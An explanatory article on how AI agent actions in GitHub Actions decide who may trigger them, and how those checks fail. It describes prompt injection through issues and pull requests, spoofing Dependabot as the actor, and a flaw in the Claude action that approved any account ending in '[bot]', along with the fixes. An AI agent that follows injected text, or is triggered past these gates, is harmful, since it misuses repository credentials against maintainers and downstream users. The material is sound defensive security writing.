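# Identity-based authorisation for AI agents in software pipelines and its failure modes

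## How an AI agent gets its authority in a software pipeline

Software projects keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. People who want something from a project usually open an issue (a numbered report of a bug or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change that someone with authority may merge into the code). GitHub, the largest host of repositories, also runs automated jobs on them through GitHub Actions. A project's maintainers write instructions for what should happen when, for example, somebody opens an issue, and GitHub starts a machine to carry them out. Engineers call this a pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery).

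For most of the service's history, these jobs ran fixed scripts. Many now run an AI agent, a language model that reads text, plans several steps and uses tools to edit files, run programs or post comments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply ready-made components for this, called agent actions (claude-code-action, codex-action and run-gemini-cli, respectively). Projects use them to sort new issues, review pull requests and repair failing tests. Because the agent often holds credentials that can alter the project, many pipelines decide whether it may run by checking who triggered it.

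The best public figures on use come from *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which also tested attacks on such pipelines in live repositories. In September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files (automated job definitions stored in a repository) that refer to the Claude action, 2,200 that refer to the Codex action and 1,600 that refer to the Gemini action. Each file counts once, regardless of how often it runs or who can start it. Files also outnumber projects. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, traced 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions to 10,792 repositories, about 1.24 files each. The search also misses private repositories and workflows that call an agent's command-line program directly. The counts are enough to establish the order of magnitude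 and the Claude action's lead, but not to estimate how many pipelines are open to attack.

### Roles, forks and bot accounts

A person's role in a repository determines what they may do there. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles, from least access to most: read, triage, write, maintain and admin. Someone with the read role can open issues, comment, and send pull requests from a copy of the project. Someone with triage can also apply labels and close or assign other people's issues. Write adds pushing code, merging pull requests, editing workflows and managing the project's stored secrets. Maintain adds changing some settings and pushing to protected branches, and admin adds everything else, including managing who has access.

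Gates, the checks that decide whether a run or the agent within it may proceed, commonly require the user to have write access. This is because a person with write access can already edit the workflow, so refusing them the agent would protect little. The argument is weaker when the agent's credential allows more than the write role does, such as pushing to a protected branch.

Here, an outside contributor is anyone who can open issues or pull requests but has no write access. On a public repository, that means nearly everyone with a GitHub account. GitHub's own term "outside collaborator" refers instead to someone outside an organisation whom the organisation has given a role, which may well include write access. Outside contributors propose code through a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. They control everything in the fork, including its workflow files, and send a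 pull request from it to the original, which GitHub calls the base repository.

A GitHub App is a registered integration that acts through its own bot account, whose name ends in [bot]. It gets its permissions when an administrator accepts them during installation, and it uses them with an installation token, a short-lived credential for the repositories where it is installed.

In Anthropic's setup instructions for the Claude action, someone with admin access installs the App, stores an authentication secret and adds a workflow file. A secret is an encrypted value that GitHub stores for the project and passes to the workflows that name it; this one lets the runner call the model. The agent's authority therefore comes from the project's administrators and is in place before any issue arrives, regardless of who later triggers the agent.

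### One run, from issue to label

Wang and colleagues describe a simplified version of a real workflow from openai/codex, the repository of OpenAI's coding agent. In the workflow, when somebody opens an issue, an agent reads it and picks labels for it so that maintainers can find related reports.

The run begins when GitHub records a new issue as an event, along with the issue's title, its body and the account that opened it. The issue's author completely controls the title and body but cannot substitute another account name, because GitHub fills it in. In this case that account is also the actor, the account GitHub identifies as having caused the event.

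GitHub then looks for workflows that list this kind of event. For a new issue, it takes the workflow file from the default branch, the project's main line of code, so the maintainers control its contents. The file defines one or more jobs, each of which runs on a machine called a runner. A job consists of steps, and each step runs a command or calls a reusable action. In the labelling workflow, the agent chooses labels in one job and a second job applies them.

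Before the agent starts, the action checks the account that triggered the run against a rule that the maintainers set. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, only users with write access can run the action by default, and maintainers must list anyone else they want to admit. An issue sorter that kept this default would ignore almost every bug report from the public, so the openai/codex workflow admits all users.

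Many actions do not offer such a setting. Among 1,033 candidate AI-assisted actions, Wang and colleagues found only 21 with an explicit control over who may call them. Of the candidates, 301 turned out to use no language model, but 21 is still under 3 per cent of the remaining 732. The analysis concentrated on the settings that an action exposes to workflow authors, so it could miss a check in an action's code. In most cases, a project that wants to restrict who may call an action has to build the check into its own workflow.

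Next, the workflow assembles the agent's prompt from the maintainers' labelling instructions and the issue's title and body. The prompt therefore mixes the maintainers' text with a stranger's, and the model has to distinguish the two. An agent with a broader task also reads repository files, earlier comments, logs and the changed lines of a pull request, each with its own author.

The job also needs credentials, so GitHub creates a workflow token (GITHUB_TOKEN in the files) at the start of every job. This is an installation token for an App that GitHub installs when a project turns Actions on. It works only in the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The maintainers choose its permissions in the workflow file. Microsoft notes, in an account of a flaw in the Claude action, that a runner can also receive cloud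 credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for outside services, depending on how the project configured the workflow.

In the last step, the agent returns a list of labels, and the second job reads the list and uses its own credentials to attach the labels to the issue. Maintainers have set the kind of change that can be made, but the stranger's text has influenced which labels the agent picked. Wang and colleagues separate two routes for that influence, and the labelling workflow contains both. The text can steer tools that the agent itself operates, or it can pass through the agent's answer into a later script that treats it as trusted.

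Changes made with the workflow token generally don't start further workflow runs, which prevents endless loops. GitHub exempts only two events, both of which exist for starting workflows deliberately. The restriction doesn't apply to an App acting with its own installation token, so the App's comments and commits can start other workflows.

### Why the trigger changes the privilege

An issue triggered the labelling agent. If a pull request had triggered it, its permissions would have depended on which of two similarly named events the workflow listed.

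For a pull_request event, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge commit, a trial combination of the proposed change and the current code. An outsider who proposes a change from a fork therefore controls the workflow itself. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, GitHub compensates by giving the run a read-only token and none of the project's other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve the run first. For a pull_request_target event, GitHub takes the workflow file from the base repository's default branch instead. Since only the project's own code runs, GitHub supplies the secrets and a token with write access.

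| Event | Who can cause it in a public repository | Where the workflow file comes from | Workflow token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | Accounts with write access | The pushed commit | As the workflow sets it | Available |
| issues, issue_comment | Anyone with an account | Default branch | As the workflow sets it | Available |
| pull_request, from a fork | Anyone with an account | Merge commit, which the contributor controls | Read-only | Withheld |
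| pull_request_target, from a fork | Anyone with an account | Default branch | As the workflow sets it, often with write | Available |

Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that early GitHub workflows received a token that could read and write almost everything in their repository, except when they ran from forks. Those runs got a read-only token, so maintainers could not automatically label or comment on outside pull requests. GitHub added pull_request_target in 2020 to solve that. In February 2023 it made the default token read-only, but only for new organisations and repositories, so an agent in an older project may still receive the broad token unless someone has changed the setting.

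AI agents give projects another reason to use the privileged pull_request_target event. An agent action usually needs a secret key to reach its model, and a pull_request run from a fork cannot access one. A pull_request_target run can, so a project can use that event to have an agent review every outside contribution without a maintainer's involvement. Isbarov and colleagues ran into the same restriction and switched Google's sample workflow to pull_request_target for their tests.

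GitHub says the event is safe to use only if the workflow never executes code from the fork. Building or testing a contributor's code breaks this condition because the code runs with access to the project's secrets, which security researchers call a "pwn request". GitHub's guidance does allow a workflow to fetch a stranger's code if it only inspects the code as data, and that distinction is clear enough for ordinary scripts. But what an AI agent reads can change what it does, so an agent can comply with the rule and still do what a stranger wants.

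In 2026 GitHub acted against the older form of the problem. GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout component that by default blocks fetching fork code in pull_request_target runs. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that runs that people without write access can start could no longer write to the default branch's cache, a store of reusable files that more trusted runs later load. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set December 2 as the date for blocking the event in all public repositories whose policies do not expressly allow it.

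Neither the block nor the checkout rule covers issue and comment events, which carry similar privileges. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, cite the Python package elementary-data, whose workflow inserted comment text directly into a shell script. In April 2026 an attacker's comment ran as code in that script with a token that could write to the repository, and the project's release process then published a malicious version. No AI agent was involved. The flaw was treating a stranger's comment as code, and the fix is to pass such text only as data and give the run a token without write access.

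### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation decides what they may do. GitHub reliably authenticates the author of an issue, and nothing in the labelling example depends on a forged identity. The problem lies in what the project authorises once it knows who the author is.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if its operator had written it. It resembles the elementary-data flaw, but Wang and colleagues stress that an attack on a shell script has to be valid code, which a careful programmer can block by quoting the text properly, while an attack on an agent only has to be persuasive. No equivalent of quoting reliably stops a model from following text it has to interpret. Isbarov and colleagues report that leading models are increasingly unlikely to follow instructions placed in the body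 of a pull request. This lowers the odds of a successful attack but doesn't change what the agent can do when one succeeds.

The broader pattern is older than language models. In his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to keep its own authority separate from the user's request. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority for something they lack the authority to do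 themselves.

The issue sorter fits the description closely. Applying a label requires at least the triage role, which the workflow has and the stranger who opened the issue does not. If the stranger's text gets the agent to apply a particular label, the stranger has exercised a triage power through the deputy. The damage here is a misfiled bug report, but it can be worse when the agent has more tools. On a fork of a large documentation project, Microsoft found an issue-resolving agent that could search files, read them and open pull requests for anybody who filed an issue. Someone had already induced it to propose a harmful change to a page. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change, unless the project had automated merging too.

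### Three questions behind one check

A pipeline can try to keep strangers from instructing its agent by checking the account that triggers each run. Whether this works depends on how well that one check can establish three separate things, namely who started the run, who wrote what the agent reads, and what the run may do.

When a stranger opens an issue and the labelling agent reads only that issue, the person who started the run also wrote the text. Checking one checks the other, which is probably why checking only who started the run seems natural. But a maintainer might comment on the stranger's issue and ask a more capable agent to fix the bug. The maintainer started this run and passes any test of write access, but that test does not cover the text the agent reads. The agent still reads the stranger's report, perhaps with comments from several other people, and it may hold a token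 that can push code. The gap is wider for a nightly job that sorts the whole backlog, because a timer starts it and the material may come from hundreds of authors.

The workflow usually fixes what a run may do. Once past the gate, a project founder and an account created that morning get the same token permissions, secrets and agent tools. The pull_request event is an exception, because GitHub reduces a run's privileges when the code comes from a fork. Most workflows triggered by issues and comments make no such adjustment, so a user's access depends entirely on whether the gate lets them through.

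Identifying who started a run can be difficult because GitHub attaches several identities to an event and to the run it triggers, and these do not always refer to the same account.

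## Choosing which identity field to check

A workflow reads these identities from the github context, a set of variables that GitHub fills in for every run. GitHub's *Available contexts* defines github.actor as the user who triggered the initial run and github.triggering_actor as the user who initiated the current one, so the two can differ when somebody re-runs a job. The context also holds the event's payload, GitHub's full record of what happened. The payload includes the sender, which is the account whose activity produced the event, and for a pull request, the account that opened it (github.event.pull_request.user.login). Each commit, or saved change to the code, also has an author name and email address.

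The word "initial" in the definition of github.actor is easy to misread. It refers to the original run as opposed to its re-runs, not to the first run on a pull request. Every update to a pull request can start a new run with its own actor. The table shows one pull request at three moments.

| Identity | An outsider opens a pull request from a fork | A bot later updates its branch | A maintainer re-runs the job that the update started |
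|---|---|---|---|
| github.actor | Outsider | Bot | Bot |
| github.triggering_actor | Outsider | Bot | Maintainer |
| Event sender | Outsider | Bot | Bot |
| Pull request author | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| Commit author | Any name the outsider typed | Bot on its own commit, any name on the others | Same as before the re-run |

Until July 2022, GitHub gave a re-run the privileges of whoever started it, so a maintainer could raise a run's privileges by re-running it. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced that re-runs would keep the privileges of the first run's actor. That rule covers only the privileges GitHub itself grants. If a project's own gate reads github.triggering_actor and a maintainer re-runs a refused job, perhaps mistaking the refusal for a random failure, the gate checks the maintainer instead of the outsider and lets the agent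 start work on the outsider's material.

The commit author is the weakest of the five identity fields because Git accepts any name and email address, as ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* demonstrates. In the elementary-data attack, the malicious commit carried a forged github-actions[bot] author, according to *github actions is the weakest link* (2026). A cryptographic signature is much better evidence of origin. Hutchings (2019) announced that GitHub would sign bots' commits by default, which lets a workflow check whether a bot made the commits that bear its name.

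### How an outsider can make Dependabot the actor

Dependabot is GitHub's bot for updating a project's dependencies (the outside packages it uses). When a new version of a package appears, the bot opens a pull request that adopts it. Many teams have a workflow that merges these pull requests automatically. Merging needs write access, so the workflow often runs on pull_request_target, and it often begins by checking that github.actor is dependabot[bot].

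Vincent, of the security firm Synacktiv, showed in *GitHub Actions exploitation* (2024) that outsiders can pass a check that the actor is Dependabot. Dependabot works in any repository whose owner turns it on, including an outsider's fork. The outsider can open a pull request to the original project from a branch that the bot maintains in the fork. When the bot updates that branch, GitHub records an update to the pull request and names Dependabot as the actor. The check then passes, even though the outsider opened the pull request and prepared most of its contents.

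Spring Security, a widely used Java security framework, had such a workflow, with every write permission GitHub can grant. The workflow fetched the pull request's code, read the project's version number from a file in it, and merged the pull request if the project had an open milestone for that version. When Vincent tested this on a copy, the workflow blocked the attacking account at first, then merged that account's file into the main branch once Dependabot had become the actor. The related spring-session project had the same flaw, and the maintainers fixed it in both projects.

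The workflow in tRPC, a library for building programming interfaces, was shorter. It used a token from the project's secrets to turn on automatic merging if the actor was Dependabot or Renovate, another dependency bot. GitHub's automatic merging waits for the tests and reviews the branch requires, so the harm would have depended on those requirements. tRPC's maintainers have since fixed the workflow too.

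Vincent's scanner had first flagged Homebrew, a package manager whose workflow also ran on pull_request_target and fetched the pull request's code. The attack failed there because Homebrew's condition required Dependabot to be the pull request's author, and Vincent knew of no way to make the bot open a pull request in a repository that the attacker doesn't control. An outsider can get the bot to update a pull request, which changes the actor but not the author.

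Many other projects had the faulty actor condition but were still safe because their next step called fetch-metadata, Dependabot's own action that reports which package a pull request updates and how large the version change is. According to Dependabot's *Fetch Metadata Action* (2021), it returns this information by default only if Dependabot opened the pull request and created every commit in it. Otherwise the step fails and the merge doesn't happen. Some of these teams probably added the step only to tell small updates from large ones, and a maintainer who later removed it as unnecessary would also have removed the only working identity check.

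### From a faulty condition to a published miner

The flaw can affect projects well beyond the repository that contains it. *Release-Drafter To google/accompanist Compromise* describes the same condition, found shortly after Vincent's article, in the repository of Release Drafter, an action that thousands of projects use to prepare release notes. A workflow fetched the pull request's code and ran a set-up step that the code could influence. Anybody with a GitHub account could have obtained a token able to move the action's version tags, and so replaced the code that other projects run. Google paid $7,500 for a report showing the effect on one of its repositories. Release Drafter's maintainers deployed a fix on 1 November 2024, after a reminder.

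In December 2024 an attacker used the technique against Kong's Ingress Controller, open-source software that routes traffic into clusters of servers. That August, Kong had moved one workflow to pull_request_target and let Dependabot past its permission checks so that the bot's updates could be tested sooner. An anonymous researcher reported the weakness on 25 November. Kong replaced its secrets and moved the workflow back to pull_request, but missed some old, unused branches.

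At the time, GitHub took the workflow file for a pull_request_target event from the branch the pull request targeted. On 23 December an attacker opened a pull request against an old branch and stole an access token. About a day later the attacker published a version of the software containing a cryptocurrency miner, which users downloaded 202 times. GitHub closed this gap a year later. According to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), the workflow file for this event has always come from the default branch since 8 December 2025, so fixing it there is enough.

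Vincent's cases all ended with a workflow merging the outsider's code. BoostSecurity's *Weaponizing Dependabot* extended the technique to workflows that don't merge or fetch anything. Some scripts insert the name of the pull request's branch directly into a shell command, as elementary-data's did with comment text. Requiring the actor to be Dependabot doesn't remove the risk. The bot names its own branches by a fixed pattern, but BoostSecurity found two ways to make it update a branch whose name the outsider had chosen. One relied on a Dependabot command that GitHub removed in January 2026, and the other still worked afterwards. The fix is the same as for elementary-data, whoever the actor is.

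BoostSecurity also argues that little of this is specific to Dependabot. Any public GitHub App may have the same problem if, like Dependabot, it is trusted, can be influenced by outsiders, and does work that teams want to automate.

### Why GitHub's restrictions on Dependabot did not help

GitHub had restricted Dependabot's runs more than three years before Vincent's article, but for a different reason, which was to stop a compromised package from capturing secrets when the project tested the new version. From 1 March 2021, it treated runs that the bot triggered through pushes, pull requests and reviews as if they came from a fork, giving them a read-only token and no secrets (GitHub, 2021).

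The change broke a lot of automation, and GitHub partly reversed it after complaints. From 11 October 2021, GitHub again let workflows raise the token's permissions for pushes and pull requests, though read-only remained the default. In November, GitHub began giving these runs Dependabot secrets, which a project stores separately from its ordinary ones. A project can therefore give the bot's runs a credential for a private package registry without exposing its publishing keys.

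These limits mostly did not apply to workflows triggered by pull_request_target. In December 2021 GitHub began giving those workflows a read-only token and no secrets, but only when Dependabot had created the base branch (the branch that would receive the change). GitHub's current documentation repeats this condition and adds in brackets that Dependabot must be the pull request's author. These conditions differ because Dependabot's ordinary pull requests go to a branch that people created. Dependabot created neither an outsider's prepared pull request nor the project's main branch, so that pull request meets neither condition. Its run gets the same token and secrets that the workflow would give to any other pull request.

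In *Troubleshooting failures when Dependabot triggers existing workflows*, GitHub offers three remedies to teams whose automation broke. They can skip the job when github.actor is Dependabot, move part of the work to pull_request_target, or give the run Dependabot secrets and explicit permissions. In *Dependabot Actions troubleshooting suggestions might be insecure*, Marcono1234 (2025) objected to the actor condition because an outsider could use it to get a workflow skipped, and proposed checking the pull request's author instead. Marcono1234 also suggested dropping the pull_request_target advice, since Dependabot secrets and explicit permissions meet the same need with less risk.

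Marcono1234 was not certain of either point, and GitHub's documentation staff passed the matter to a specialist. Both pieces of advice were still on the page in June 2026. The objection to the actor condition seems right, since it follows directly from Vincent's findings, but its importance depends on the job. Skipping a deployment does no harm, but skipping a security scan or an agent's review might. The case against pull_request_target is more a matter of judgement, because GitHub considers the event safe when the workflow never runs the fork's code. GitHub has changed the examples in its guide to automating Dependabot, where an older version checked github.actor and a newer one checks the pull request's author and the repository's name.

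### The same confusion in agent actions

An agent action can contain the faulty condition even if the project's own workflow does not. By default, the Claude and Codex actions refuse any account without write access, but both have settings that admit bots. The security company Wiz examined these settings in *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* (2026). A quick search found several popular projects that let Dependabot start the Claude action, presumably so that the agent can review package updates.

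The action compared the name of the actor, the last account to update the pull request, with the project's list of allowed bots. Wiz made Dependabot the actor on a pull request that its own researcher had prepared, much as Vincent had done. In the logs, the action rejected the researcher's account in one run and accepted Dependabot in the next. The list worked as written, but the action did not check who had prepared the pull request.

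This is worse for an agent than for a merging script, because the outsider's text alone can steer the agent. An agent can read a pull request's title, description and changed lines through GitHub's interface without fetching the fork's code, so the protection GitHub added to its checkout component in June 2026 doesn't apply.

Wiz and BoostSecurity disagree about which events are vulnerable to the technique. Wiz includes runs triggered by a comment, and describes a way to get Dependabot to post one. BoostSecurity says in its table that an outsider can't make the bot comment in someone else's repository. Until this is settled, a project that lets Dependabot trigger an agent by commenting would be wise to assume that Wiz is right.

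OpenAI changed its action in response to Wiz. In October 2025, the instructions in OpenAI's *codex action* described a single setting, allow-bots, that let any GitHub App or bot account bypass the write-access check. According to OpenAI's *Security*, the setting now covers only github-actions[bot], the account that acts with the workflow token. Maintainers have to list any other bot by name in a new setting, allow-bot-users, which accepts no wildcard. As a result, allow-bots no longer covers Dependabot, but a project that adds Dependabot to allow-bot-users may bring the problem back.

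Anthropic clarified in its documentation that allowed bots do not need write access. Maintainers can now see how much they allow by listing a bot, but Wiz reports no change to the comparison. With either action, it is safer to leave Dependabot off the list or to check the pull request's author separately before the agent runs.

### Repairing the check

Checking the pull request's author instead of github.actor is the smallest fix, and it would have stopped Vincent's attack on Spring Security and tRPC. Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* tells its developers to make this change for Dependabot, and zizmor, a scanner for workflow files, recommends it more generally.

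The author check works because a pull request's author never changes, but for the same reason it can't show who added later commits. Someone with write access, or a stolen token that grants it, can push to a branch that Dependabot created in the project's own repository, and the bot remains the author. BoostSecurity therefore considers the author a safer field to check only when the event is not an update to the branch. It also recommends protecting the bot's branches as strictly as the main one if Dependabot can bypass branch rules. For automatic merging, BoostSecurity's *Confused Deputy Auto-Merge* also requires that the pull request not come from a fork, which blocks the outsider's prepared branch even if someone finds a way around the author check.

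A condition that specifies who is allowed is safer than one that specifies who is excluded when a maintainer later adds another trigger to the workflow. The new event may lack the field being checked, and GitHub substitutes an empty string for a missing field. For example, a new issue has no pull request author, so a condition requiring the author to be Dependabot fails and the job doesn't run, whereas a condition requiring the author to be anyone except Dependabot succeeds and the job runs for everybody.

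Even in a genuine Dependabot pull request, an agent reads text by people who have no role in the project, because Dependabot copies the updated package's release notes and commit messages into the description. The author check correctly passes, but it provides no assurance about that text.

Verifying the commits catches some of what the author check misses. The workflow has to check every commit, because the latest may be the bot's while the rest of the branch is an attacker's, according to zizmor. By default, fetch-metadata checks both the author and the commits. The skip-commit-verification option stops it from requiring signatures, and projects on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves, have to use it. The skip-verification option disables the author check as well. A valid signature shows only that Dependabot made the commit. The new version of the package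 may still be malicious, which was GitHub's concern in 2021.

Removing privileges from the run makes the identity check less important, because an outsider who passes it gains little. Kong did this when it moved its workflow back to the `pull_request` event, and GitHub advises maintainers to ask first whether that event would be enough. When it isn't, GitHub Security Lab, the company's security research team, suggests splitting the work between two workflows. The first handles the outsider's code without access to secrets. When it finishes, the `workflow_run` event starts the second, which has that access.

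When a pipeline is split into an unprivileged and a privileged workflow, the outsider controls the unprivileged one, so the privileged one has to treat every file and value it receives as untrusted. An agent in the privileged workflow would also read this material, which the outsider may have written. BoostSecurity lists the actor, the sender and the commit author as unreliable for workflow_run, so checking identity is no easier in the privileged workflow.

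GitHub's checkout block removes some privilege automatically, but it covers only some of Vincent's examples. Since 16 July 2026, it has applied to workflows that follow a major version of the component. Spring Security's workflow did, so its attempt to fetch the fork's code would now fail. The block would not have affected tRPC, whose workflow merged without fetching anything, or Homebrew, whose workflow fetched the code with GitHub's command-line program. Projects that fix the component to an exact older version have to update it themselves.

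### Checking the author's standing

The repairs described so far suit a check that admits one bot. A project that wants its agent to serve maintainers needs to know how each person is related to the repository. GitHub's payloads include this information for the author of a comment, issue or pull request, in the field `author_association`. Wiz recommends checking this field for the Gemini action and others that have no access control of their own. For runs that start from a comment, it suggests a condition that admits only `OWNER`, `MEMBER` and `COLLABORATOR`.

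Unlike github.actor, the field is tied to the person who wrote the comment, so a bot's later activity can't change it. It also needs no extra request to GitHub, so a workflow can check it before any job starts.

But the association values MEMBER and COLLABORATOR don't show whether an author has write access. According to GitHub, MEMBER means that the author belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, and COLLABORATOR means that somebody has invited the author to collaborate. A large organisation may have many members who can only read a given project, and a collaborator may have only the triage role. Wiz's condition can therefore admit people whom the default check in the Claude or Codex action would refuse.

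The field can also understate a person's standing. In a change to an NVIDIA project, rwgk (2026) reported that authors with write or maintain access appeared as CONTRIBUTOR when their pull requests came from forks. In *fix(pr-review): API-fallback collaborator check + authorized_users input (#253)*, cbeaulieu-gt (2026) found the same value on a maintainer's own pull request and attributed it to GitHub not disclosing private organisation membership. Both explanations may be correct.

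These errors keep legitimate users out, which is inconvenient but safe. A locked-out maintainer may be tempted to work around them by adding CONTRIBUTOR to the accepted values, which is dangerous. CONTRIBUTOR means only that the author has previously committed to the repository, so anyone who once had a spelling correction merged could then start the agent.

Both developers switched to GitHub's permission interface, which returns the account's current role. In rwgk's version, a "not found" reply means that the author isn't a collaborator, and any other error stops the workflow because the author's role is unknown. rwgk found that the lookup needed a token with permission to write to the repository's contents. A project can run the lookup in a separate job so that the agent's own job doesn't hold that permission.

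The workflow must also look up the right account. For a pull request, GitHub Security Lab recommends checking the author's permissions. Checking github.actor instead would bring back the original confusion. Bots need separate treatment because the versions of the Claude and Codex actions that Wiz examined could skip the lookup for any account whose name ended in [bot].

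## Deciding whether bots and outsiders may start the agent

Checking an account's role is enough for a project that wants its agent to serve only maintainers. Many projects also want to allow runs started by bots or by people with no role in the repository, which a role check would block. The Claude and Codex actions both have settings for these cases.

| Who may start the agent | Claude action | Codex action | Typical use |
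|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with write access | Default | Default | Tasks that maintainers request |
| Named bots | `allowed_bots` with a list | `allow-bot-users`, or `allow-bots` for github-actions[bot] | Chained automation, review of bots' changes |
| All bots | `allowed_bots` with a wildcard | No longer available | Automation with many bots |
| Named outsiders | `allowed_non_write_users` with a list | `allow-users` with a list | Regular contributors without write access |
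| Everyone | `allowed_non_write_users` with a wildcard | `allow-users` with a wildcard | Sorting new issues |

The default is the safest choice, and it has little downside when maintainers request the work themselves. It is too strict for issue sorters like the one in openai/codex. GitHub's *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* describes a maintenance agent that runs with a lower trust threshold than GitHub normally uses for public repositories, so that it can see issues from first-time contributors.

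One compromise is to start the run only when someone with write access labels an outsider's issue. OpenAI mentions this design and adds that the issue's text is still untrusted. A maintainer also has to look at each issue first, which is much of the work the sorter was supposed to save.

A project that wants an agent workflow to start when another workflow finishes has to make some exception for bots. In *pre_activation role check fails for workflow_run events (should use workflow-based trust)*, microsasa describes a workflow set up this way. GitHub names github-actions[bot] as the actor of such a run. That account has no role in the repository, so the role check fails and the agent's run ends without an error.

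### The [bot] exception in the Claude action

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an exception for bots that was much too broad. The Claude action's permission check normally looked up the actor's role and approved those with write or admin access. But if the actor's name ended in [bot], the check approved the account without looking up its permissions. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the problem to Anthropic on 12 January 2026.

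A name ending in `[bot]` is good evidence that the account belongs to a GitHub App, but it doesn't show that the App has any connection with the project. The exception was based on the assumption that an administrator had installed the App. That is true of most bots that maintainers see in their own repositories, which may be why the assumption seemed safe.

Anyone can register an App and install it on their own repository. RyotaK found that the resulting installation token can open issues and pull requests on any public repository, even those without the App installed. The App's bot account is then the actor for any workflow that the issue starts. The action would approve it as a trusted bot, although an outsider controlled both the App and the text of the issue.

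A developer could hardly have learned this from GitHub's guide to App permissions. The guide explains that Apps have no permissions by default, and the only implicit permission it mentions is to read public resources on behalf of a user who has authorised the App.

Participants in a GitHub community thread, *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, had found that tokens with read-only access to issues could still open new ones in public repositories, contrary to GitHub's reference documentation. One participant saw the same with installation tokens. Their explanation is that anyone may open an issue on a public repository, so GitHub doesn't require the token to carry a permission for it. The thread concerns repositories that the token could already reach, but RyotaK and Wiz both report that an App can do the same in repositories where it isn't installed.

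### Why tag mode was safe and agent mode was not

The Claude action has two modes. In tag mode, it responds when somebody mentions Claude, usually in a comment. In agent mode, it carries out a prompt the maintainers wrote into the workflow, such as one to look for duplicates of each new issue.

Tag mode had a second check, which looked up the actor's account type on GitHub and refused anything other than a human user. An App's account has the type "Bot" whatever permissions the App holds, so this check blocked an outsider's App that had passed the first one. Agent mode had no second check, so the name ending alone was enough to get an App through.

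*fix: add checkHumanActor to agent mode* (ashwin-ant, 2026) added the same check to agent mode, so bots fail it unless the maintainers have listed them in `allowed_bots`. The fix was part of v1.0.30. The change is dated 15 January, but RyotaK gives 16 January, probably because of time zones.

ashwin-ant's description does not mention a security flaw. It gives the purpose as preventing rapid repeated runs, which had led to bans for some users. An agent that pushes a commit can trigger its own workflow again, and a check for human actors stops the loop. Tag mode may therefore have owed its protection to a precaution against loops. Anthropic may also have chosen a neutral description so as not to advertise the flaw before projects had updated. Either way, a maintainer reading the release notes had no reason to treat the update as urgent.

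In November 2025, Anthropic already stated in its documentation that Apps and bots could not start the action by default, "for security reasons". This was untrue in agent mode until the January fix, so a reviewer who compared a pipeline's settings with the documentation would not have found the problem either.

Some projects depended on the missing check. The fix stopped the AI code reviews at kernel-patches, a project that tests proposed changes to the Linux kernel. The project's developers wrote on 19 January that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug", and they restored the reviews by listing the bots they wanted to allow. An explicit list is also easier to audit, because it shows which bots the project meant to admit.

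RyotaK kept finding ways to bypass the protections, and Anthropic kept fixing them until April. v1.0.94 includes all the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS v4.0 severity scale and paid $3,800, plus $1,000 for the later bypasses.

The rating reflects what an outsider could do after passing the gate, including obtaining a token that could change the repository's code. The action's own repository ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action for every project that uses it. The Hacker News reported no public sign that anyone had used this route against a live project. RyotaK had demonstrated it only in test repositories.

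### The same exception in the Codex action

Wiz found almost identical code in the Codex action, but OpenAI's code approved a name ending in `[bot]` only if the maintainers had turned on `allow-bots`, which was off by default. Codex projects were therefore not exposed under the default settings, whereas Claude projects in agent mode were.

The choice was still easy to misunderstand. OpenAI's description of `allow-bots` used the phrase "GitHub Apps/bot accounts", which a maintainer could reasonably take to mean the Apps installed on the project, but the setting applied to every App on GitHub. Since January, the wildcard in the Claude action's `allowed_bots` has had the same effect.

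OpenAI narrowed `allow-bots` in response to Wiz, so the Codex action no longer has a setting that admits every bot. Anthropic kept its wildcard but now warns that an allowed bot need not be installed on the repository. This means that on a public repository with the wildcard set, anyone's App may be able to start the agent with its own prompt. Anthropic advises maintainers to list bots by name, or to give the workflow the fewest permissions possible if it needs the wildcard.

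OpenAI's response is stronger because it also protects maintainers who copy a workflow without reading the security page. Anthropic's has the advantage of leaving existing pipelines unchanged, and the kernel-patches case shows that a stricter rule can break legitimate automation. A reviewer should treat the wildcard in a public project as permission for any outsider to start the agent. Listing the allowed bots by name is much safer, though if nobody has taken a listed name, an outsider may be able to register an App under it.

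### Checking an App's permission on the repository

Both actions check whether a person's account can write to the particular repository. Neither made the equivalent check for an App, which is whether an administrator has installed it there and with what permissions.

One likely reason for the omission is that GitHub's usual lookup of a collaborator's permission was designed for people. Copilot (2026), in *Fix assertTrustedCheckoutRuntime for bot/app actors (Copilot, dependabot)*, repaired a script that failed because this lookup can return "not found" for an App. Treating that error as a refusal locks out legitimate bots, as happened to microsasa. Approving every name that ends in [bot] avoids the error but also lets in other people's bots.

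GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's own framework for running agents in Actions, has a better rule. Maintainers list the bots that may start the agent, and the framework also checks that each one is installed on the repository, which the Claude action had assumed. An outsider can't meet that condition because installing an App requires an administrator's approval.

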